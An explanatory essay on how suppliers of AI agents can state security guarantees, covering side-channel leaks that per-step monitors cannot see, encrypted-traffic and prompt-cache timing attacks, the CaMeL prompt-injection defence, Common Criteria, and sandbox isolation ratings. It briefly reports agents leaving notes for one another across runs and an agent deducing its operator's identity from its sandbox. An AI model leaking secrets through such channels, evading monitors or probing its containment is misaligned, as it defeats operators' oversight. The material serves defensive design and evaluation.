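In *Hyperproperties* (2010), Clarkson and Schneider showed that noninterference is a property of a set of runs rather than a single run. Finding a breach therefore requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the secret had been different.

Suppose the company doesn't want outsiders to know whether it has begun selling abroad. Its agent may contact one website, which publishes exchange rates. The agent looks up a rate only if that week's sales include a payment in a foreign currency:

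| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential sales data | Includes a foreign payment | Includes only domestic payments |
| Agent's request to the website | Asks for the euro rate | None |
| Does a step break a rule? | No | No |
| What the website's owner sees | One request from the company | Nothing |

The request contains no sales data, and the agent has permission to make it. But if the website's owner can recognise the company's requests and knows how the agent works, they can tell which run took place.

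A monitor watching Run A can't detect the problem, because a safer agent that requested the euro rate every week, whatever the sales data contained, would take identical steps. The monitor would therefore have to allow both agents or block both. The agents differ in what they would do in Run B, which the monitor doesn't observe.

A tester can sometimes restart an agent with a different secret and check whether its visible behaviour changes. Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident were similar, but they tested the model's beliefs. Such comparisons can reveal a leak but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every possible secret. Language models also vary from run to run, so the tester needs many repetitions to tell a leak from random variation.

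A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule that applies to each run separately. The company could forbid the agent from contacting any website once it has opened the sales data. Any request would then come before the agent knew the secret, so the request could not depend on the secret. Alternatively, ordinary software could fetch the euro rate at the same time every Monday, whether or not the agent needed it. seL4's fixed schedule likewise gives each partition its full turn, even if the partition has nothing to do.

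These rules also block, or add steps to, actions that would have been harmless. The first rule would stop an agent from looking up a public holiday after reading the sales figures. This is often acceptable for an unattended agent with a narrow task, but it would make a general research assistant much less useful.

### What encrypted traffic and fast answers reveal

An agent that uses a hosted model has to exchange messages with the model's provider, even if every other connection is closed. Encryption hides the content of these messages, but not their size or timing. Many services stream each word or part of a word as soon as the model produces it, so an observer can see a long series of sizes and delays.

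In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this series reveals the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from the encrypted traffic alone.

For 17 of the 28 models, the classifiers could identify a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. The researchers projected this result to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target. The projected "100% precision" is less certain than it sounds. At that ratio, a classifier would make one correct identification per 50,000 unrelated conversations, so one false alarm in the same number would make half of its identifications wrong. The study used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions,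 so an error that rare would probably not have appeared. The results still clearly show that the traffic reveals something about the topic.

McDonald and Bar Or also tested three defences: adding random text to each message, sending several words at once, and inserting fake messages. On one model particularly hard to protect, each defence lowered the classifier's score from about 98% to between 93% and 95%, where 100% is perfect. Sending at least five word-parts together removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. The researchers thought random text probably made the attack impractical with current methods, although it did not eliminate the leak.

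They began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. All the measurements predate the fixes and involve models that are now old, so they don't show how much today's services leak.

The company with the sales agent can easily reduce this exposure by having the provider send each answer in one piece, so that an observer can see only its total size and how long it took. The company doesn't need streaming, which lets people start reading immediately, because nobody is watching the agent at night.

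Response times can also reveal information to other customers. Providers often use prompt caching, which stores the work a model has done on the beginning of a prompt so that it can respond faster when another prompt begins the same way. If customers share a cache, one of them can infer from an unusually fast response that somebody else recently sent similar text.

Gu and colleagues tested for this in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) by comparing response times statistically. They found caches shared between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI. Caching was harder to detect when prompts were short or had less text in common. After the researchers reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

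Giving each customer a separate cache is better than disguising the delays, because one customer's prompts then don't affect another's response times. It also keeps most of the speed advantage, since an agent's prompts usually resemble its own earlier ones. But if everyone in a company shares one cache, an employee might still learn something about a colleague's prompts, much as OpenAI's agents noticed one another's downloads.

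### An agent defence that lists its gaps

CaMeL is a defence against prompt injection that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It shows that designers of agent software can also state what a guarantee leaves out. One model writes a program from the user's request without seeing any untrusted data. A second model reads the untrusted data but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a policy. If a customer record contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the instruction can't add that step to the program.

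CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system and discussed a timing channel that their implementation reduces. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) recounts their conclusion that CaMeL "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks". Such leaks are hard to stop by tracking data, as the exchange-rate example shows. The decision to send the request to the website depends on the secret, but the request itself contains nothing from the sales records, so the software finds nothing in it to block.

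The designers also excluded attacks that affect only text. A sentence planted in the sales data could make the weekly report misleading without causing any forbidden tool call. A manager acting on false figures might do the company more damage than a slow leak through timing.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes ways to narrow the gap. If the number of times a program repeats a step depends on confidential data, the software could limit the repetitions, combine them into one request, or switch to a strict mode. In strict mode, actions that change something would need the user's approval or would not run.

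Nobody is there at night to approve anything, so the sales agent would need the version that blocks. More complete tracking would also make the checking software larger and therefore harder to verify. seL4's developers could prove as much as they did partly because their kernel is so small.

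## How a guarantee can be stated so that operators read it correctly

Any supplier can write down what its product protects, what it protects against and what must be true for the protection to work, even though few could prove their software correct as seL4's developers did. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, databases and smart cards, requires developers to state these things in a document called a security target.

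### Writing down threats and assumptions

A security target covers one version of one product. Its main parts are:

- the boundary of the product, described so clearly that no reader could doubt whether a part or feature belongs to it
- the threats, each of which combines something valuable, an action that would harm it, and whoever or whatever might take that action (an accident or a computer process counts, as well as a hacker)
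- the assumptions about the product's surroundings, for example that nobody will connect it to an untrusted network
- the objectives, divided into what the product has to achieve and what its surroundings have to achieve.

The developer also has to show which objectives deal with each threat, so that any gaps are visible in the document. Suppose the supplier of the sales agent lists two threats: the agent might change sales records, and it might slow the database down for other users. If the only objective is to prevent changes to records, a reader can see that nothing deals with the slowdown.

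Evaluators take the assumptions as true without testing them, so Common Criteria allows assumptions about a product's surroundings but not about the product itself. If a developer can't get enough evidence about another company's component, that component counts as part of the surroundings, and the security target has to state that it must work as intended. A description of OpenAI's test environment in this form might have included the assumption that the package service contacts only public registries. An evaluator would not have checked this, but a reviewer would have seen how much depended on it. An operator should therefore read the assumptions as a list of things to check.

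The standard also requires a security target to name the type of product without misleading customers. It gives two examples of misleading names: calling a product a "firewall" when it is secure only if everyone who can connect through it is harmless, and calling a product an operating system for personal computers when it is secure only without a network connection. Neon's "read-only" mode, which left the write tools available, would surely have broken this rule.

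A security target can still leave out a threat that matters to the customer. The standard does not cover how developers choose which threats to include, though it warns that the usefulness of an evaluation depends strongly on this choice. "Countering" a threat can mean preventing it, but it can also mean making the harm less likely, keeping backups or buying insurance, so a customer has to check which the developer means. These details come from the 2022 edition. ISO (2026), the international standards organisation, published a newer edition of this part in May 2026.

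### Rating tools, host and network separately

An operator choosing a sandbox may only want to know how strong it is. But a sandbox can be strong in one respect and weak in another, so a single rating can mislead. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes software that the UK's AI Security Institute released in August 2025 for testing agents. The accompanying protocol classifies isolation along three axes:

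- Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can run code.
- Host isolation stops the model from escaping into the computer that runs the sandbox, or damaging it.
- Network isolation controls which outside systems the model can reach.

A guarantee can list host isolation and network isolation separately, since the word "sandbox" can cover both. For example, OpenAI strengthened them through separate changes. It improved host isolation by moving its test runs to small virtual machines, and network isolation by removing the package service.

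UK AISI also states that in 2025 its main concern was agents damaging infrastructure by accident, and that it was still researching defences against models that deliberately attack their sandbox. Operators can infer that a sandbox suitable for containing accidents may not be suitable against deliberate attacks. The toolkit offers containers for simpler tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones, and the person responsible for a test is supposed to choose between them with a technical lead.

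None of the three axes directly covers what an agent can learn from its own surroundings. In another test, UK AISI blocked all external network access except through internal proxies to language models, and asked an agent to find out where it was running. The agent identified the institute from domain names in the network settings and security certificates. It also worked out the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. The axes also don't explicitly cover separation between runs, which failed when OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another.

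Even a rating on one axis can leave out exceptions. METR runs its tests on a system called Hawk, which has an isolation level named "strict". According to METR's *Hardening high risk evals*, a tester can keep this level and still add exceptions, including one that allows every internet domain. Two tests can therefore both run at "strict" although only one has access to the open web. METR's design records each exception beside the level, so operators will see it if they read the whole setting, but not if they read a summary that gives only the level.

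### Separating effects from what the software knows

Both approaches describe barriers around an agent. The model by Trofimov and Novikov, whose count of MCP annotations showed how little suppliers declare, starts instead from the agent's effects on the world. The model applies to a workflow, a series of actions with a common purpose, such as booking a trip. The software running the agent eventually either commits the workflow, treating it as complete, or aborts it.

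The model keeps one record of the effects that happened and another of what the software observed, which is "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown" for each attempted action. "Unknown" applies only to the second record, because an effect either happened or didn't. An effect *survives* if it happened and nothing later neutralised it. A workflow is safe if its surviving effects are consistent with how it ended.

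In the main example, an agent has 1,500 euros for a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost 1,600 euros, so the software aborts the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. The user has paid 900 euros for a trip that will not take place, even though both tools worked correctly and the software had the outcome of each booking.

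Trofimov and Novikov define eight such anomalies and four guarantee profiles, each named after the kind of problem it excludes:

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | Profile that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One action takes effect twice | Unknown-safe |
| Missing effect | The software commits a workflow although a required effect never happened | Unknown-safe |
| Orphaned compensation | The software tries to undo an action without knowing whether it happened | Unknown-safe |
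| Residue | An aborted workflow leaves an effect behind | Compensation-safe |
| Premature effect | An effect that may not survive happens before the workflow's outcome is settled | Speculation-safe |
| Contaminated effect | A committed effect depends on another that does not survive | Speculation-safe |
| Conflicting effects | Two workflows change the same thing with nothing to control the order | Externally mediated |
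| Phantom compensation | An outsider's reaction outlasts the effect that caused it | Externally mediated |

The flight is an example of residue. A tool that quotes prices without booking would have prevented the purchase, because the software could have compared the price of 1,600 euros with the budget before spending anything. A hotel or airline could also offer a provisional booking that expires unless the customer confirms it.

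A profile name is also a short label, so operators could misread it too. "Compensation-safe" rules out residue only if every cancellation works. A supplier could truthfully use the term for a travel agent's software, and a customer who overlooked that condition could still lose 900 euros on a non-refundable flight.

The last anomaly involves someone outside the workflow. Suppose a company's agent offers to buy 500 chairs, the supplier orders timber because of the offer, and the agent then withdraws it. Call the offer e and the timber order x. The history is:

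1. The agent's action produces e.
2. The supplier produces x, which depends on e.
3. The withdrawal neutralises e.
4. e does not survive, but x does.

The agent's software could correctly report that it had undone everything it did, even though the supplier is left with the timber. The sales agent could cause the same problem by correcting a report after the manager has acted on it.

### What no wrapper around a tool can guarantee

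Operators usually can't see inside the tools their agents call. Trofimov and Novikov argue that software around such a tool cannot provide certain guarantees by itself, however well its developers write it:

- If a call ends with an unknown outcome and the tool offers no way to establish what happened, the software cannot finish the workflow safely. Repeating the call may duplicate the effect, committing may leave it missing, undoing it may produce a refund for a payment nobody made, and aborting may leave residue. Waiting avoids these risks, but then the workflow never ends.
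- If two workflows cause irreversible effects that conflict, there is no general way to repair the result afterwards. Something has to control the order beforehand.
- If an outsider may react to an effect, as the chair supplier did, the only general remedy is to control who can see the effect before it is final.
- If a workflow needs irreversible effects from several tools, the software cannot ensure that either all of them happen or none do. The tools themselves have to support a preparation step before the final one.

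The paper presents these limits as consequences of its definitions and leaves formal proofs for later. The first and last limits are credible because they resemble well-known problems in database research.

Operators should be suspicious of a supplier that promises each payment will happen exactly once, whichever payment service the customer connects, because the supplier's own software can't guarantee this alone. The payment service has to help, for instance by recognising a repeated request and returning the original result.

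Trofimov and Novikov compared the stated coverage of six systems and found that none dealt with all eight anomalies and none controlled outsiders' reactions. For some tasks, a stricter profile isn't possible. An agent that negotiates a price has to send an offer to find out how the other side will respond, so it can't keep every effect private until the outcome is settled.

The model excludes security violations, planning mistakes and tools with incorrect descriptions, so an agent could satisfy all four profiles while leaking a customer list. The profiles can complement a statement about isolation but can't replace it.

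### A bounded guarantee for admitting tools

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) gives a narrow guarantee and states what it excludes. The system it describes decides which MCP servers a host may use. Each server publishes a short signed document with its identity and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. Before any tool call, the host checks that the signature comes from a key the operator trusts, that the key's owner may vouch for that class, and that the server's level is high enough for the task. The operator also lists the permitted tools for each server, and the host refuses all others.

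Metere claims that the host admits only servers that pass its checks, runs only listed tools, and logs every decision in a way that reveals tampering, and that nobody can add trusted keys while the system is running. Metere assumes that attackers can't forge signatures and that the host computer is secure.

Metere also says that the system does not inspect the data that crosses the connection, protect customers who share an installation from one another, or stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its permitted tools. An operator can therefore learn from a signed document who vouches for a server, but not whether a tool labeled read-only actually is.

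The tests support the property about listed tools. A small language model invented 27,025 different tool names to try to get past the list, and the host refused them all. The host accepts only exact matches, so any name not on the list should fail, and the large number of names adds little evidence. Earlier tests were more useful because they exposed a weakness in how the system tied a signed document to a server's address, which Metere then fixed. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the product, so these are the vendor's own tests.

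Even here, operators have to know which edition they are using. The stricter edition refuses a server that fails the checks, while the open edition warns and lets the host continue. The paper's main example, which connects an agent to Gmail, doesn't use the signed document because Google doesn't publish one. It relies instead on Enclawed's own signed connector and the list of permitted tools.

### Guidance from standards bodies in 2026

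In October 2026, the US technical standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued joint guidance. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.

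NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI". Several of its practices match the failures of that summer:

- Limit communication between agents to the intended channels, and use infrastructure only once where possible.
- Identify and restrict routes for unauthorised communication across internal and external systems.
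- Send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict allowlist where possible.
- Expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often.
- Have people and AI systems attack the controls before putting them into use.

These are instructions for building an environment. An operator could follow them all and still describe the result only as "isolated". But the work they require, such as mapping indirect routes and testing controls, would produce most of the facts a good description needs.

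The guidance's term "control incident" also needs careful reading. It means an incident in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise its operator's limits, and actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed. If the sales agent emailed the customer list to a stranger because someone had planted an instruction in a record, the company could truthfully report that prompt injection had caused no control incidents, even though its customers' data had leaked.

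In August 2025, NIST announced a plan to adapt its catalogue of federal security controls to AI, including autonomous agents (Waters, 2025, *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*). On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft that defines terms for attacks on agents and for defences against them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. Shared terms would make suppliers' threat lists easier to compare, but wouldn't ensure that the lists are complete.

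### A statement for the sales agent

Suppose the company with the sales agent has taken the precautions described so far. The agent reads only a table of weekly totals, its code runs in a sandbox without a network connection, and ordinary software emails the report to one fixed address. The table below fills in what the published approaches ask for, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
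| Resources covered | The sales database, the sandbox that runs the agent's code, and the program that emails the report |
| Effects excluded | The agent cannot change any record, or read anything except weekly totals by region. Its code cannot open a network connection or look up a name. It cannot choose who receives the report. |
| Indirect paths | The model's provider receives every prompt, including the totals. The email program has internet access, but it accepts only the text of the report from the agent. |
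| Effects that remain | Queries use processor time, hold locks and leave entries in the database's log. The report may be wrong, and the manager may act on it before anyone corrects it. |
| Assumptions | The agent's account cannot call any database function that writes. The sandbox software has no flaw that would let code escape. The provider keeps to its contract on storing prompts. |
| Tests | On 1 December 2026 the database administrator tried to change a record, read a customer's details, open a website and look up an outside name. All four attempts failed. Nobody outside the company has tested the setup. |
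| Failure | If the sandbox cannot block the network, the agent does not start. If the email program cannot tell whether it sent the report, it checks its folder of sent messages before trying again. |

The resources, excluded effects and assumptions in a guarantee correspond to parts of a security target. The indirect paths follow from the US guidance and from OpenAI's ban on "direct or transitive" internet access. The effects that remain serve the same purpose as the exclusions in seL4's proof. Checking before resending a report avoids duplicating an effect.

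The table shows that the employee's original label, "read-only", is accurate but incomplete. "No internet access" is true only of the sandbox, not the agent as a whole, since the totals go to an outside provider every week. The company may well accept that, but it might never have considered it if it had seen only the label.

Suppliers often don't state what happens when a protection fails, although this can void the rest of the guarantee. The *Sandbox* page in the documentation for mistral.rs, a program that runs language models, is a good example of disclosure. The program runs model-written Python code in a sandbox. By default, if the computer lacks some of the features the sandbox needs, the program continues with whatever protection is left, so an operator may have set the network to "none" without anything enforcing it. A stricter setting makes the program report an error instead.

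The same page lists the threats the sandbox addresses, such as code that uses up all the memory or sends data over the network. It also discloses that on Apple computers, mistral.rs accepts limits on memory and processor time but does not enforce them, and it recommends a container or virtual machine for operators who need those limits. Web searches still work when the network setting is "none", the page warns, because they run on the server, outside the sandbox. These disclosures let operators plan for the gaps, which they would probably miss if they saw only that the program had accepted their settings.

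### How people read labels

A more complete statement helps only if people read and understand it. Most of the evidence on whether they do concerns consumers. In *Your Secrets Are Safe* (2018), Yuxi Wu and colleagues studied private browsing, which mainly stops the user's own device from keeping a history. They showed each of 460 people one of 13 explanations of the mode. Twelve came from real browsers, and one was a vague explanation included for comparison. Each person then answered questions about 20 situations.

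The explanations failed to correct most of the misconceptions the researchers tested. More than half of the participants thought that Google would not save the searches of someone logged in to a Google account, and about 40% thought that websites could not estimate the user's location. About a quarter expected better protection from viruses. Some explanations made particular misconceptions more common.

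The participants had just read an explanation when they answered questions about it, so most of their mistakes can't have come from not seeing the text. More likely, the word "private" had already given them an idea of what the mode did, and a few accurate sentences did not displace it. If so, adding a correct description under a misleading label, as AWS did with Sandbox mode, isn't enough, and the supplier has to change the label too.

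A standard format can also help readers. In *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), an online study of 764 people by Kelley, Cesca and colleagues, participants found information faster and more accurately in standardised short formats than in ordinary privacy policies. But a standard format isn't enough if readers don't know its terms. For *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022), Zhang, Feng and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users about the labels that Apple requires for apps. The users found the structure confusing and some of the terms unfamiliar, and they could not connect the labels with the settings on their phones.

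Another problem with those labels is that app developers fill them in themselves. In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch and colleagues opened each of 1,687 apps from the German App Store, recorded its network traffic without using it any further, and searched the traffic for data they had placed on the phone. At least 276 apps (16%) sent data that their labels did not declare. The true share is probably higher, because many apps send more once somebody uses them.

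The results about readers apply only partly to operators. Operators tend to know more about computers than the average phone user, can test a setting themselves, and may have to answer for a leak. But almost all the software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues felt more comfortable with read-only permissions, so expertise doesn't remove the effect of a reassuring word. Operators probably make the same kind of mistake as the people in the browser study, reading a narrow promise as a broad one, but the percentages could be quite different.

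The result about app developers applies better here because it doesn't depend on who reads the label. Tool suppliers also describe their own products, and Shi and colleagues found similar mismatches there. These mismatches are a strong reason to state who tested a guarantee and when.

### Objections to fuller statements

The browser study suggests that people misread even short statements, and few operators would work through a full security target before connecting a tool. Common Criteria deals with this by requiring descriptions at several levels of detail, starting with an overview of a few paragraphs for customers comparing products. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* is shorter still, with a two-column table that lists four things an agent can reach and four it cannot. For instance, the agent can reach the current project's files but not other files on the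 computer.

A short table like Cambridge's is probably the best format for most operators, because it puts what the agent can still do next to what it can't. But one entry on the "available" side is network access "limited by the active network policy", so a reader has to look up the policy to learn what access the agent has. The full statement is still worth writing for the few people who will use it, such as a security reviewer or an investigator after an incident. Software could also use parts of it, for example to refuse to start an agent when the last test is too old.

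A stronger objection is that nobody can list every effect. Trofimov and Novikov concede that their catalogue can't be absolutely complete, since outsiders can react in endless ways. A long list of exclusions may even mislead readers into thinking that everything else is safe.

A supplier can avoid part of this problem by listing the effects it permits and forbidding all others. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and execution isolation*, a chapter of an industry handbook, recommends that a sandbox's contract name the assets it protects and the effects it permits, such as reading one input. Shi and colleagues set a condition of the same form for tool descriptions, which must disclose every effect of the code. Operators usually notice when a list of permitted effects is incomplete, because something useful fails, but perhaps nobody notices when a list of forbidden effects omits one that should have been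 blocked.

This works only where the enforcement mechanism can recognise the effect. A firewall can block every destination that isn't on a list, but no mechanism can block every consequence of a permitted email. For timing, load and outsiders' reactions, the supplier can only name the effects it knows about and say that the list is incomplete. Even an incomplete list is useful, because an operator who knows that a report might mislead the manager can arrange for someone to check it.

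Strict limits make agents less useful, and Davidovich and colleagues measured the loss for coding agents working under tight policies. But a company can describe its limits accurately without making them strict. If its agent needs to search the web, the company can allow that and state the exception in writing. METR's named exceptions work this way, as long as they appear wherever the word "strict" does.
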